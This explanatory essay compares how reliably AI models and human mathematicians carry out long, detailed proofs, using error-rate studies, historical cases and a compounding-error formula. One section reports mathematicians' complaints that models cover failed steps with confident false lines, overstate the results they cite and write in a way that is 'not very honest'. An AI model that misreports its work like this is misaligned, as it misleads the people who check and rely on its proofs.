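# How reliably AI carries out long, detailed proofs, compared with people

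## What a long, detailed proof demands

A mathematical proof establishes a statement through steps a reader can check. Some proofs depend on one surprising idea, but many others are largely routine work, such as choosing tolerances in the correct order, carrying constants from one page to the next, and going through every case. Each line may be easy, but a single wrong one can leave the conclusion unsupported. People lose track of these details. Language models now write research proofs too, and mathematicians disagree about how far to trust them with this routine work.

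The strictest definition of a proof goes back about a century, to David Hilbert. In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, Nesterov (2026) restates it as a list of formal statements in which each entry is either an axiom of logic or a statement "B" that follows from two earlier entries, "A" and "A implies B". The last entry is the theorem. Nesterov knows of no mathematician who ever tried to submit an article in that form. Mathematicians publish *written proofs*, which use ordinary mathematical language and leave the small steps for human readers to fill in. A *formal proof* uses a language exact enough for a computer to check every step; Lean is the program most used for this.

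A language model is a program that computes, for a given text, how likely each possible next word or piece of a word is. It writes by picking one, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Models for mathematics write a long working text of attempts, calculations and corrections before they answer. This text serves as scratch paper, since each new word depends on the text so far. Alon, Bloom, Gowers and colleagues discuss one such text in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026). It came from an OpenAI model that disproved an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry. Arul Shankar, one of the contributors, observed that the model went through a wide range of ideas quickly, then worked methodically towards the proof once it had reached the crucial idea.

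### A short proof in which the order matters

A standard theorem from a first course in analysis shows what routine work involves. It is about a sequence of functions f_1, f_2, ... that approach a limit function f.

A function f is continuous at a point x if small changes in input produce small changes in output. More precisely, for every tolerance ε > 0 there is a distance δ > 0 such that f(x+h) is within ε of f(x) whenever |h| < δ. A sequence of functions f_n converges *uniformly* to f if for every ε > 0 there is a number N such that, from the N-th function on, f_n(x) is within ε of f(x) at all points x at once. The theorem is that if every f_n is continuous and the convergence is uniform, then f is continuous.

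Nothing is known directly about how f behaves near x. But f_N is close to f, and f_N is continuous, so the proof goes from f(x+h) to f(x) by way of f_N, in three parts:

- the distance from f to f_N at the point x+h;
- the distance that f_N itself moves between x+h and x;
- the distance from f_N back to f at the point x.

The distance between f(x+h) and f(x) is at most the sum of the three parts, so for any ε > 0 it is enough to make each part smaller than ε/3. By uniform convergence, some N makes the first and third parts smaller than ε/3 wherever x and x+h lie. With N fixed, f_N is a single continuous function, so its continuity at x gives a δ > 0 that makes the middle part smaller than ε/3 whenever |h| < δ. The three parts then add up to less than ε, which completes the proof.

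N has to come before δ because δ is a distance for one particular function, and N determines which function that is. N depends only on ε.

A weaker hypothesis is that the sequence converges *pointwise*, meaning that for every ε and every point x, there exists an N such that f_n(x) lies within ε of f(x) for all n ≥ N. The words are almost the same, but "there exists an N" now comes after "every point x", so each point may need its own N. The order in which "for every" and "there exists" appear is called *quantifier order*, and it determines what each chosen quantity may depend on.

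The functions xⁿ on the interval from 0 to 1 show what goes wrong. Each is continuous, but their pointwise limit jumps from 0 at every x below 1 to 1 at x = 1. At x = 1 with ε = 0.3, the proof allows 0.1 for each part, and the first part needs one N that works at every point close to 1. But at 0.9 the powers fall below 0.1 only from n = 22, at 0.99 from n = 230, and at 0.999 from n = 2,302. If the prover chooses N = 22, continuity of x²² at 1 gives a δ of about 0.0048, but at every point below 1 within that distance, x²² is above 0.9 while the limit is 0. To get below 0.1 at the point 0.9953, the prover has to raise N to 489. That shrinks δ to about 0.0002, and points within that distance need a larger N again. Every larger N shrinks δ further, so no choice of N and δ completes the proof.

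The failed proof looks almost exactly like the valid one. nLab's *Cauchy sum theorem*, an entry in an online mathematics reference work, prints the faulty version twice. The first printing uses the letters n and h each in more than one context, and the final inequality reads smoothly. The second gives each use its own letter, which makes it visible that the inequality joins quantities not shown to be equal. The entry repairs the proof by assuming either uniform convergence or *equicontinuity*, the condition that a single δ works for all the functions f_n. Under equicontinuity, the prover can validly choose δ first and N afterwards, even a separate N for each h. "N before δ" is therefore not a general rule, because the right order depends on the theorem's hypotheses.

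### Cauchy's theorem of 1821

The failed proof comes from Augustin-Louis Cauchy's 1821 textbook *Cours d'analyse*. He stated that if the terms of a series are continuous functions near some value, and the series converges there, then its sum is continuous too. Modern readers take this to mean pointwise convergence, which makes the theorem false. *A two-track tour of Cauchy's Cours* (2021) summarizes what followed. Niels Henrik Abel noted in 1826 that the theorem "suffers exceptions". One exception is the series sin x + ½ sin 2x + ⅓ sin 3x + …, whose partial sums are all continuous but whose total is a sawtooth wave with jumps. Cauchy kept silent on the matter for decades, then published a revised statement in 1853, which required the sum of any stretch of far-out terms to "always" become infinitely small. By then Philipp von Seidel had already repaired the theorem using uniform convergence,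 in 1847 according to nLab.

Historians dispute what Cauchy meant. Judith Grabiner blamed his vocabulary, because "always" could suggest "for all x" as well as "for any epsilon", and mathematicians of the time had only words to distinguish such conditions. Bascelli, Blaszczyk and colleagues (2017), in *Cauchy's infinitesimals, his sum theorem, and foundational paradigms*, reply that Cauchy reasoned with infinitesimals, nonzero numbers smaller than every ordinary positive number, and that "always" extended the condition to infinitesimal inputs. Cauchy did test the sawtooth series at x = 1/n for an infinitely large n. The remainder was about 0.62, so the series fails the 1853 condition and is not a counterexample to the revised theorem. In modern theories of infinitesimals, that condition is equivalent to uniform convergence, and the revised theorem is true. The 1821 version is harder to defend.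 Abraham Robinson, who founded the modern theory, took it to require convergence only at ordinary points and judged it incorrect, according to *Historical infinitesimalists and modern historiography of infinitesimals* (2022).

Even an expert on the most famous quantifier error in mathematics has misdescribed it, which suggests how difficult the subject is. In 1983, Grabiner attributed the confusion to the difference between "for every epsilon, for every x" and "for every x, for every epsilon". Bascelli and colleagues point out that these two clauses are logically equivalent. They are a party to the dispute, but they are right on this point, because order matters only where "for every" and "there exists" alternate.

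### More parameters

The proof of the theorem above requires two choices. Research proofs in analysis often require many more, and a modest extension of this theorem requires four. Suppose the continuous functions f_n take values between −1 and 1 on the whole number line and converge to f uniformly on every bounded interval, though perhaps not on the whole line. The goal is to compute a weighted average of f over the line, with a continuous weight that totals 1, to within ε by sampling a single f_N at finitely many points.

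| Quantity | What it has to achieve | What it may depend on |
|---|---|---|
| K | The weight outside the interval from −K to K totals less than ε/4 | ε |
| N | f_N stays within ε/4 of f on that whole interval | ε, K |
| δ | f_N times the weight changes by less than ε/(8K) between points closer than δ | ε, K, N |
| M | M equal pieces of the interval are each shorter than δ | K, δ |

The errors from ignoring the far ends of the line, replacing f by f_N, and sampling are then at most ε/4 each, so their total is less than ε. Keeping track of constants, tolerances, indices, cases and hypotheses in this way is called *bookkeeping*.

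These choices would fill half a page in a textbook, but when they are spread over three hundred lines with lemmas in between, a writer has a lot to remember. If a later lemma needs a larger K, then N, δ and M are all out of date, and so is every line that used them. The tolerance for δ contains K because small sampling errors add up over an interval of length 2K. A writer who remembers only "some fraction of ε" and uses ε/4 gets an error that grows with K. The assumption that the functions stay between −1 and 1 is used only once, to make the far ends of the line negligible, so it is easy to forget it two hundred lines later and apply the result to a function without that bound.

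The disproof of the unit distance conjecture has the same structure. Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that among n points in the plane, the number of pairs exactly 1 apart grows barely faster than n. The counterexample comes from an infinite sequence of number systems called number fields. In the version of the proof that Alon and colleagues print, r is 510,510 and limits one measure of the fields' size. The value of k + 1 is 18r³/π, rounded up to a whole number. A suitable prime p fixes a spacing δ = p^(−2k). Two further quantities are u = (k + 1)/r² and v = r/2. All these quantities have to stay the same for every field in the sequence, even though the size of the fields grows without limit.

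The argument works if u is greater than 36v/π. With the values put in, the two sides differ only because k was rounded up. That small margin gives a number of unit distances that grows like n to the power of about 1 + 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸. Any excess over 1, however small, refutes the conjecture, but a single extra factor of 2 in the wrong direction would have eliminated the excess here.

### Execution and its errors

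Mathematicians spend most of their time finding insights and then turning them into step-by-step deductions, according to Quanta Magazine's *Mathematical Beauty, Truth and Proof in the Age of AI* (2025). The second activity is *execution*, which means carrying out the steps of an argument whose plan is already known. In the theorem on uniform limits, the plan fits in one sentence, "compare f with a nearby f_N and split the difference in three", and the rest of the proof is execution.

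In the *Remarks*, Timothy Gowers proposes a way to quantify the division between finding a proof's idea and carrying it out. Let k be the length in bits of the shortest series of hints from which an expert could reconstruct the proof, and t the time the reconstruction takes. The difficulty of the proof is then something like 2^k + t. The first term measures the search for the idea, since an expert without hints could still try all 2^k possible series of that length. The second is mostly execution. For the unit distance problem, Gowers guesses that the hints would be fairly short. The first is "Look for a counterexample", which takes about one bit, or somewhat more because hardly anyone expected one.

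The difficulty of carrying out an idea can deter a mathematician from pursuing it, even when the idea is right. Jacob Tsimerman, who had briefly worked on the problem, recalls that he too had thought of using number fields of increasing degree, the idea that proved correct. He was put off because he found the prospect "very scary": it is hard to keep track of how large everything is in such a construction, and the work takes a lot of time and often comes to nothing.

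Errors of execution affect a proof in different ways. A *gap* is a necessary step that the proof does not justify, whether or not the step is true. In the sampling proof above, the same δ has to work on the whole interval from −K to K. A writer who says only "by continuity" leaves a gap, because continuity at each point does not guarantee a single δ without a further theorem. A *recoverable error* is local, and an author can repair it without changing the argument. For example, someone who allows ε for each of the three parts, where ε/3 was needed, ends with 3ε and can start again from a smaller tolerance. A *fatal error* stops the proof from establishing its conclusion, as when the prover uses one N for all points although the convergence is only pointwise. The stray factor of 2 in the unit distance proof would have been recoverable, since a larger k restores the margin. If k had needed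 to grow with the fields, the error would have been fatal to the proof as it stands. A reader who finds a wrong constant therefore still has to work out what depends on it.

### Two views of the models

One view is that language models are unusually well suited to this work because they have a patience for detail that people lack. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, which built the model he was discussing, takes this view in an interview in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (Johnson, 2026). He says some of his own past proofs were mentally taxing because "you have to keep so many things in mind" and make them all fit, and that AI "definitely has an advantage" there. Mathematicians outside the company make related but more cautious claims. Thomas Bloom writes of "superhuman levels of patience", though he means a readiness to follow paths that a person would have dismissed,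 which is closer to searching for a proof than to keeping track of its details. Tsimerman thinks AI systems may be able to work for longer in treacherous territory without being overwhelmed, but adds that this is "not yet robustly true".

The opposing view is that a model's mistakes hide in the tedious passages. Its best-known advocate is Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto. Howlett (2026), in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, spoke to him after the first round of First Proof, a test of AI on unpublished research problems. In Howlett's paraphrase, the models overstate the known results they cite, or bury a crucial mistake deep in a long calculation, where a reader easily misses it. Litt said that students make errors too, but they are not trying to, while "the models are not very honest." Martin Hairer, a Fields medalist,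 told Johnson in June 2026 that AI does not always get a proof right, that it takes a lot of effort to be sure when it has, and that the writing is somehow not "honest". Terence Tao, another Fields medalist, told Live Science, in *Proof by intimidation*, that AI arguments will look convincing whether they are right or wrong.

The two views are more compatible than they sound. In a Nature article, Litt himself grants that models do not get tired or demotivated. Stamina affects whether a writer is as careful at line 400 as at line 10. Litt's complaint is about what a model writes when a step fails, and a model could carry every constant correctly for fifty pages and still cover such a step with a confident false line. The long calculation needs the least attention from a reader if Bubeck is right, but it may need the most if Litt is.

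Working mathematicians still check AI's work closely. Idrissi (2026), who uses language models a great deal in research at Université Paris Cité, wrote in October in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* that the models "still need considerable supervision". Idrissi asks two or three other models to find what is wrong with a promising argument, then personally reads it critically, because agreement among the models does not establish that the argument is correct.

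## How often mathematicians make mistakes, and why

The claim that AI needs close supervision implies a comparison with people, but mathematicians have seldom counted their own errors. In *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers* (2022), the computer scientist Leslie Lamport found only one earlier article with relevant figures. It gave the share of papers whose authors had published a correction, which authors rarely do.

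### Errors in published papers

Lamport based his own estimate on reviews by George Bergman, an algebraist at Berkeley, for *Mathematical Reviews*, which publishes assessments of new papers. Few of its reviewers read the papers closely, but Bergman did. Lamport went through the first 51 of Bergman's reviews and judged that 17 of them, a third, reported a serious error. He defined this as an incorrect statement, in a proof or a result, that the author had believed to be correct, excluding typing mistakes and errors that were easy to correct.

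In a few talks between about 2009 and 2019, Lamport said that about a third of published papers contain incorrect theorems. He withdrew that claim in *Errors in Proofs* (2019) because the third also includes papers in which only the proof is wrong. Eight of the 17 reviews reported an incorrect result, and two of those eight papers went wrong because they relied on other papers that Bergman had found to be incorrect. Bergman eventually wrote 84 reviews. By Lamport's count, 28 of them, again a third, report serious errors, and 11 (13%) report incorrect results.

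Bergman reviewed papers in his own area, ring theory, and they were not a random sample. Even a random sample of 84 would leave a range of roughly 24% to 44% for the error rate. Lamport also had to guess what each author believed. He counted the errors in the first 51 reviews twice, about 25 years apart, and takes some reassurance from getting 17 both times. But the second time, he classed one borderline review as no error so that the totals would agree.

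Mathematicians' guesses about how often they make mistakes vary widely. In *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, Gwern quotes a remark attributed to Ralph Boas, an editor of *Mathematical Reviews*, that most new results are true but their proofs are wrong perhaps half the time. Another mathematician in the same essay put the share of seriously flawed papers closer to 1%.

AI can read far more papers than Bergman could. In *From Euler to Today*, Rivin (2025) had a model write its own proof of each paper's theorem and compare it with the original. The papers came from arXiv, where mathematicians post their work, usually before a journal has refereed it. In the latest version of the study (14 November 2025), the system found errors in 11.4% of 20,666 papers on dynamical systems and 9.6% of 23,761 on numerical analysis. The rate was 6.1% for 3,720 papers on category theory and 3.6% for 446 on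 geometric topology. It was highest, at 13.6%, for 403 papers in a history category that includes works by Leonhard Euler.

These figures are unstable. Ten days earlier, Rivin had reported 6.5% for topology, from a sample of 13,209 papers, and no errors in 93 papers on category theory. The newer text still gives the category theory figure as zero in two places. Rivin doesn't say how many flags a person confirmed, so the percentages are rates of suspected error. The system marked seven papers by Euler as faulty, and for four of them the model's own proof was also judged wrong.

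Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, did check their system's flags, though in papers about AI rather than mathematics. They reviewed 316 suspected mistakes by hand and confirmed 263 of them, or 83%. They judged 86 of these serious enough to affect a result or mislead a reader. When they planted 90 mistakes in papers of their own, the system found 60% of them. It is unclear whether a manual check would confirm as large a share of Rivin's flags.

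A more recent search looked for theorems that are false as stated. Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, describes it in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026). He and his colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems of arXiv papers and look for explicit counterexamples. Of 656 papers from January 2025 to July 2026, about 6% had a major error, meaning a central claim needs reworking. Of 137 papers from August and September 2026, 1.5% had one.

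The percentages correspond to 39 papers in the first group and two in the second. At the earlier rate, about eight of the later papers would have had a major error, so the fall is probably real, but two papers are too few to show how large it is. Gehrunger thinks some authors had already run an AI check and fixed what it found. He also suggests that more of the recent papers are partly the work of AI, and that models may be worse at spotting errors in arguments written by a model. Each counterexample was checked, but Gehrunger does not say whether by people or models.

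### Errors in a single step

The closest measurements of error per step come from outside mathematics. Raymond Panko reports in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) that people make errors in about 1% to 5% of simple but nontrivial actions, such as doing a calculation or writing a line of a program. In four large collections of industrial software, inspectors found errors in 1.9% to 3.7% of lines. In 14 laboratory studies, 967 people built spreadsheets alone and got 3.9% of the cells wrong. Panko reports in *Thinking is Bad* (2008) that purely mechanical actions, such as typing a word, go wrong less often, between 0.2% and 0.5% of the time.

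A line of a proof, like a spreadsheet formula, is short and depends on earlier entries. The comparison is loose, however, because mathematicians usually rework a proof many times before they publish it. Panko's figures suggest how often a careful person slips on a moderately difficult task, but they are not an error rate for published mathematics.

### Why the figures do not combine

| Source | Sample | What counts as an error | Who looked | Result |
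|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamport | 84 papers in Bergman's field | A serious false statement in a proof or result | Bergman read the papers, Lamport classified the reviews | 33% of papers |
| Rivin | 48,996 arXiv papers in five categories | Anything the system marked as an error | An AI system | 3.6% to 13.6% of papers, by category |
| Gehrunger | 656 arXiv papers, then 137 later ones | A counterexample that forces a central claim to change | GPT-6.1 Sol, then a verification step | 6%, then 1.5% of papers |
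| Panko | Lines of code and spreadsheet cells | Any wrong line or cell | Inspectors and experimenters | 1.9% to 3.9% of lines or cells |

The definition of an error alone can change a rate tenfold, so it would be a mistake to average these numbers or to read the fall from 33% to 6% as progress. Gehrunger's group found major errors in 6% of the 656 papers and counterexamples with a simple repair in another 30%. In a further 28%, the author's intention was clear but the literal statement had a gap. The error rate is therefore 6%, 36% or 64%, depending on which of these count as errors.

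The searches also cover different kinds of error. Gehrunger's method looks for counterexamples, which show that a theorem is false, so it cannot detect a wrong proof of a true theorem. More than half of Lamport's 28 cases were errors in the proof alone, as far as the reviews show. Gehrunger's 6% is therefore more comparable to Lamport's 13% for incorrect results, although one search relied on a specialist reading papers in his own field and the other on a model.

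Finally, a paper counts as faulty if it has one serious error anywhere. If a typical paper had 300 steps, a third of papers could contain a serious error even if only about one step in 740 was seriously wrong. That rate per step is well below Panko's rates, which include errors of every size.

### Some documented slips

Several mathematicians keep lists of errors in published proofs. One of the clearest examples, from *Some Instructive Mathematical Errors* (Brent, 2021), is a formula that first fails at the number 30.

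The formula involves two infinite sums. The zeta function ζ(s) adds up 1/nˢ over all positive whole numbers n, and P(s) adds up 1/pˢ over the primes p only. In 2016 a refereed journal published the claim that

2/ζ(s) = 2 − 2P(s) + P(s)² − P(2s).

Both sides are sums of terms of the form a/nˢ, so they agree only if the coefficient a is the same on both sides for every n. On the left, the coefficient is 0 if the square of a prime divides n. Otherwise it is 2 when n has an even number of prime factors and −2 when the number is odd. On the right, the first term gives the correct coefficient for n = 1, and −2P(s) does the same for the primes. P(s)² produces each product of two different primes twice, which matches the coefficient of 2 on the left. It also produces the square of each prime once, and −P(2s) cancels these squares.

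The coefficients on the two sides match up to n = 29. But 30 is 2 × 3 × 5, a product of three different primes, so its coefficient on the left is −2. Its coefficient on the right is 0, because the right side leaves out every number with more than two prime factors. A numerical check would have exposed the error, since at s = 2 the left side is about 1.216 and the right side about 1.223.

In 2021 Léo Agélas adapted the formula and its proof for a claimed proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture related to the distribution of primes. Brent refuted the argument by testing it on the simplest case. The hypothesis is true, and Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, released a computer-checked proof of it in November 2026. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) describes how that proof was received.

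Missing constants and special cases turn up in reference works too. The *ATLAS of Finite Groups* is a standard handbook, and *Corrections to the ATLAS of Finite Groups* lists a construction missing a factor of 3 and a definition that works only when a certain quantity is not zero. Another correction, needed in the entries for two related groups on pages 28 and 77, adds the condition that x and y are both 0 when t = 0. The compilers presumably reused the incomplete description from one entry in the other.

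In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (2026), Alonso Castillo-Ramirez describes using AI to check a few dozen papers. It reported a mistake in five of them, and he confirmed all five himself. One was in a 2023 paper that he co-wrote, where a proof wrongly describes which inputs certain functions send to the same output. His co-author, Ramón Ruiz-Medina, had noticed the problem a few months before an AI model pointed it out. The theorem still seems to hold with the correct description. For some of the other mistakes, there were counterexamples to the stated theorems. Castillo-Ramirez does not know how many mistakes the AI missed.

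### The finite simple groups

The largest recent collection of errors comes from the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics. A *group* is a collection of transformations in which any two can be combined and each can be undone, such as the 24 rotations of a cube. Finite groups break down into *simple* groups much as whole numbers break down into primes, and the classification is a complete list of the finite simple groups. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the original proof is roughly 15,000 pages long, spread over more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians.

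Most of the work in classifying the finite simple groups consists of excluding cases. Mathematicians announced the classification in 1983, but Fukui recounts that the quasithin case remained open until 2004, when Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith settled it in more than 1,200 pages.

In October 2026 the company Axiom released a Lean version of the whole proof, which AI agents wrote under the direction of engineers and mathematicians. Most of the problems the team found in the published arguments were minor, such as typos, wrong table entries and dropped hypotheses. Another 34 were noteworthy departures from the published record that the team had to resolve. Bernstein notes in *Proof errors*, a list of flawed published proofs, that the work includes counterexamples to more than 30 published claims.

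The most serious problem affected the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*. A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group G, and the normal subgroups are those that can be used to break G down. Let O(G) be the largest normal subgroup of G that has an odd number of elements. An *involution* is an element t, other than the identity, that gives the identity when applied twice, and its *centralizer* C is the set of elements that commute with t. G is unbalanced if, for some involution t, O(C) does not lie inside O(G).

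One theorem in the classification of finite simple groups determines which groups can be unbalanced. Its 1986 proof relied on an assertion to which Axiom's team found counterexamples. The theorem is still true, and Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report proving it a different way in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. Part of the classification had rested on the false assertion for forty years, although specialists had studied the proof with great care.

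If each of the 34 noteworthy problems came from a different article, they would affect about 7% of the 500. That is much lower than Lamport's figure of one third, but the two are hard to compare because Axiom's team decided what was noteworthy, and experts had already had decades to repair the literature.

### Why people lose track

Panko classifies errors using terms from the psychologists Donald Norman and James Reason. A *mistake* is a wrong intention. A right intention badly carried out is a *slip* if a movement goes wrong, such as a keystroke, or a *lapse* if memory fails. A mathematician who chooses N before understanding that the convergence is only pointwise has made a mistake. One who knows that δ must depend on K but forgets it forty lines later has had a lapse.

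Lapses become common when people must remember several things at once. In one experiment that Panko describes, participants worked out the cost of building two walls. According to the instructions, crews of two would work three eight-hour days on either wall. More than half of all errors were omissions, and in nearly all of these the participant left out the number of workers, days or hours. All three numbers were in the instructions, but they were packed into two short sentences. A mathematician who forgets the length of an interval when choosing a tolerance makes the same kind of error.

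Stress makes such errors more frequent, by an amount that depends on the task. Panko reproduces 1983 estimates by Swain and Guttman for step-by-step tasks, which follow a fixed procedure, and dynamic tasks, which require decisions and keeping track of several functions. Moderately high stress doubles an experienced worker's error rate on a step-by-step task and multiplies it by five on a dynamic one. For a novice, the factors are four and ten. Very low stress also doubles the rate, so a dull run of similar cases may be risky too. A proof with many interdependent parameters looks more like a dynamic task, even though each line is routine.

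In the same estimates, novices make at most twice as many errors as experienced workers, and the advantage of experience stops growing after about six months. If this carries over to mathematics, a professor's skill lies mostly in choosing good arguments and noticing when something looks wrong, and it gives little protection against slips such as dropping a factor of 2.

The evidence on fatigue is more indirect. Panko, following the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, argues that slow, deliberate checking is so exhausting that people can keep it up only briefly. Software inspectors also find fewer errors when they rush or when an inspection goes on too long. This suggests that mathematicians may take less care over the last page of a fifty-page calculation than over the first, though none of this evidence measures that directly.

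An author also needs to check the easy passages carefully. In a spreadsheet, a long formula is more likely to be wrong than a short one, but there are usually many more short ones, so Panko thinks most errors are probably in the easy parts. The same reasoning applies to the lines of a proof that begin with "clearly" or "similarly". They are usually correct, but there are a lot of them, and often the author has never written down the details.

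Writing "similarly" in a proof is also risky because the new case may differ from the old one in the respect that mattered. Mathematicians also copy whole arguments from each other. In 1970 Baker published a flawed argument about entire functions (functions defined by power series that converge everywhere), and later authors used the same reasoning in generalizations. In a 2018 paper that Bernstein lists, Lasse Rempe-Gillen and Dave Sixsmith showed that Baker's conclusion was false, so nobody could repair the argument. They also had to list the other papers it had affected.

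### Why readers miss errors

People are much worse at finding errors than at avoiding them. In proofreading experiments, readers catch 85% to 95% of misspellings that do not form a word, such as "ther" for "there", according to Panko. They catch only about 70% of misspellings that do, such as "love" for "live". Most slips in a proof are of the second kind. A tolerance of ε/4 looks as plausible as ε/(8K), and a reader notices the error only by working out the correct tolerance.

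Readers miss even more errors when they have to understand the content. Panko reports that people found an average of 60% of spreadsheet errors across nine experiments with over 1,000 participants. In one study of experienced developers, seven of the 14 errors were each found by fewer than 40% of participants, and no one found all 14. Panko's 2008 survey gives a detection rate of 40% to 60% for one person inspecting software, and the 2016 survey gives 20% to 40%. Omissions, such as an author's failure to check a hypothesis, are the hardest errors to find because there is no wrong line to look at.

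Kahneman's best-known puzzle suggests how a reader can feel certain and still be wrong. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. About half of people immediately answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. They have solved an easier problem without noticing. Similarly, a reader who sees "by continuity" in the previous section's sampling argument could check that the function is continuous, which it is, and move on without asking whether one δ works on the whole interval.

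Mathematicians are even less likely to read a proof closely when they trust its author. Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields medalist, found years after publication that a key lemma in one of his important papers was wrong. Bernstein quotes his conclusion that a technical argument by a trusted author, if it looks like arguments known to be correct, "is hardly ever checked in detail". Edvard Phragmén showed the same deference in 1888, when he was helping to prepare a prize-winning paper by Henri Poincaré for print. Brent quotes him as writing that he would not have hesitated to say the author "has made a great mistake here" if the author had been anyone but Poincaré. Poincaré admitted the error a year later, after the journal had printed the paper.

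Journals protect against mistakes less than outsiders tend to assume. Fukui, a psychiatrist writing as an outsider to mathematics, collects testimony from people in the field. The mathematician Melvyn Nathanson thought that most papers in refereed journals are not really refereed. Journal editors interviewed by Christian Greiffenhagen said that they first ask for quick opinions on a paper's importance, and that the later check for correctness guarantees nothing. The mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) gives a small example. A correspondent, possibly using AI, sent them a counterexample to a lemma in one of their papers. The correspondent, and apparently the referee, had missed an incorrect description of a key definition earlier in the paper.

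Refereeing works better when the stakes are high. Nick Katz found the gap in Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem while refereeing it, but few papers get a referee that good who is willing to question every line.

People may catch more of their mathematical mistakes if they also check work that seems correct. In a 1984 experiment, Carl Martin Allwood observed students solving mathematics problems. Sometimes they went back because something seemed wrong, and sometimes they checked their work only as a precaution. Panko reports that the precautionary checks often found errors the students had not suspected. A writer who rechecks only the doubtful passages of a proof will therefore miss some errors.

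### Why most theorems survive

Despite these mistakes, mathematics seems to contain surprisingly few false theorems. Gwern collects many cases and concludes that errors usually invalidate the proof but leave the result true, although he acknowledges that his evidence is anecdotal. Gian-Carlo Rota recounts that German publishers preparing David Hilbert's collected papers found so many errors that they hired Olga Taussky-Todd to correct them. By his account, she worked for three years and fixed every paper but one without major changes to the theorems. The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *More Wrong Things I Said in Papers*, recalls confessing to four substantive errors in his own publications, none of which affected a paper's main message.

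Part of the explanation is that mathematicians rarely rely on the proof alone. They have usually worked through examples and special cases before trying to prove a statement, and they may know that it fits with other results. This evidence remains when a step in the proof fails. It also influences which statements they try to prove, so a typical theorem was already likely to be true before anyone proved it.

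Many errors are also recoverable, like the tolerances in the previous section that added up to 3ε instead of ε. Others require a new argument for part of the proof, as with the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Later work also tests results, because a false result that people use often will eventually contradict something they know. This can take decades. Jan-Erik Roos published a theorem in 1961 that many people knew and used, and Amnon Neeman's counterexample appeared only in 2002.

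Lamport's data support a weaker version of the optimistic view. Of the 28 papers with serious errors, 17 (about 60%) had no reported error in the result itself. The proportion of serious errors that leave the theorem true could be higher in the literature as a whole. A single counterexample is enough to show that a theorem is false, but finding an error in the proof of a true theorem requires close reading, so many of these harmless errors probably go unnoticed.

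Some published theorems are later withdrawn or shown to be false. In 2007 Semyon Alesker retracted a result from the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, writing, "We do not know if Theorem A is true". The risk is greatest when a claim has little support besides its proof. In 2004 Phillip Rogaway published a security proof for an encryption method called OCB2, which later became an international standard. In 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu found an error in the proof and presented practical attacks on the method.

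## How small error rates add up over many steps

The estimate that an error rate of one step in 740 could spoil a third of 300-step papers comes from a simple formula for the chance that a chain of steps of any length has no errors. The formula is the same whether a person or a model writes the steps.

### The basic formula

*Per-step accuracy*, written p, is the probability that a writer carries out one step correctly, given that the steps before it are right. If p is the same at every step and errors are independent, two steps both succeed with probability p × p, and n steps with probability pⁿ. Setting pⁿ equal to s and taking logarithms gives the length at which the chance of a flawless chain has fallen to s:

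n = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Per-step accuracy | Steps at 50% chance of no error | Steps at 80% | Steps at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

When p is close to 1, the length is almost inversely proportional to the error rate, so a tenth of the errors allows a chain ten times as long. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that short tests understate progress in AI. Raising the accuracy of each step from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.9 percentage points to the score on a single-step test, but it raises the number of steps a model has an even chance of completing without error from 69 to 693.

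But a 50% chance of being correct is a poor standard for a proof. An author who gets each step right 99.99% of the time can write only 100 steps before the chance of an error-free proof falls below 99%.

### Catching and repairing errors

Authors reread their work, which changes the calculation a great deal. If the error rate per step is e and the author catches and fixes a fraction d of the errors, each step is still wrong with probability e(1 − d), and all n steps are right with probability (1 − e(1 − d))ⁿ.

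If each step has a 1% chance of error (e) and 95% of errors are caught and repaired (d), the effective error rate is a twentieth as high, or 0.05% per step. A chain of 1,000 steps then succeeds about 61% of the time, compared with about 0.004% without repair.

Catching that many errors is hard. People found about 60% of the errors in Panko's spreadsheet experiments, and at that rate the same chain would succeed less than 2% of the time. Three such readers would together catch 94% if they missed errors independently, but some errors are hard for everyone to find, so the real figure would be lower. A careless repair can also break a correct step. If rereading spoils one correct step in 1,000, the 61% drops to about 23%.

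But many errors in a proof are recoverable. If only one error in 20 is fatal, a 1,000-step proof with an error rate of e = 1% per step has a 61% chance of containing no fatal error, even if nobody rereads it. The proof would still contain about ten errors on average, and a reader would have to work out that none of them is fatal.

### When errors cluster

The formula assumes that every chain has the same error rate. Suppose half of all chains are so easy that the writer makes no errors, while the other half have an error rate of 2% per step. The average is still 1%, but 57% of 100-step chains are flawless, compared with 37% if every chain had the 1% rate. At 1,000 steps, the figures are 50% and 0.004%.

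Clustering can also make steps seem to get easier along the way, even though no individual chain becomes easier. After 100 steps, most of the chains that are still flawless are easy ones, so the average error rate at their next step is only 0.23%.

This complicates the best-known data on long tasks, from the AI testing organization METR. METR measures how often AI agents (models that act in a series of steps) complete tasks that take people different amounts of time. Ord (2025) suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that agents fail at a constant rate for each minute the task would take a person, much as radioactive atoms decay. In 2026 Ord abandoned this idea and concluded that the failure rate falls as a task goes on.

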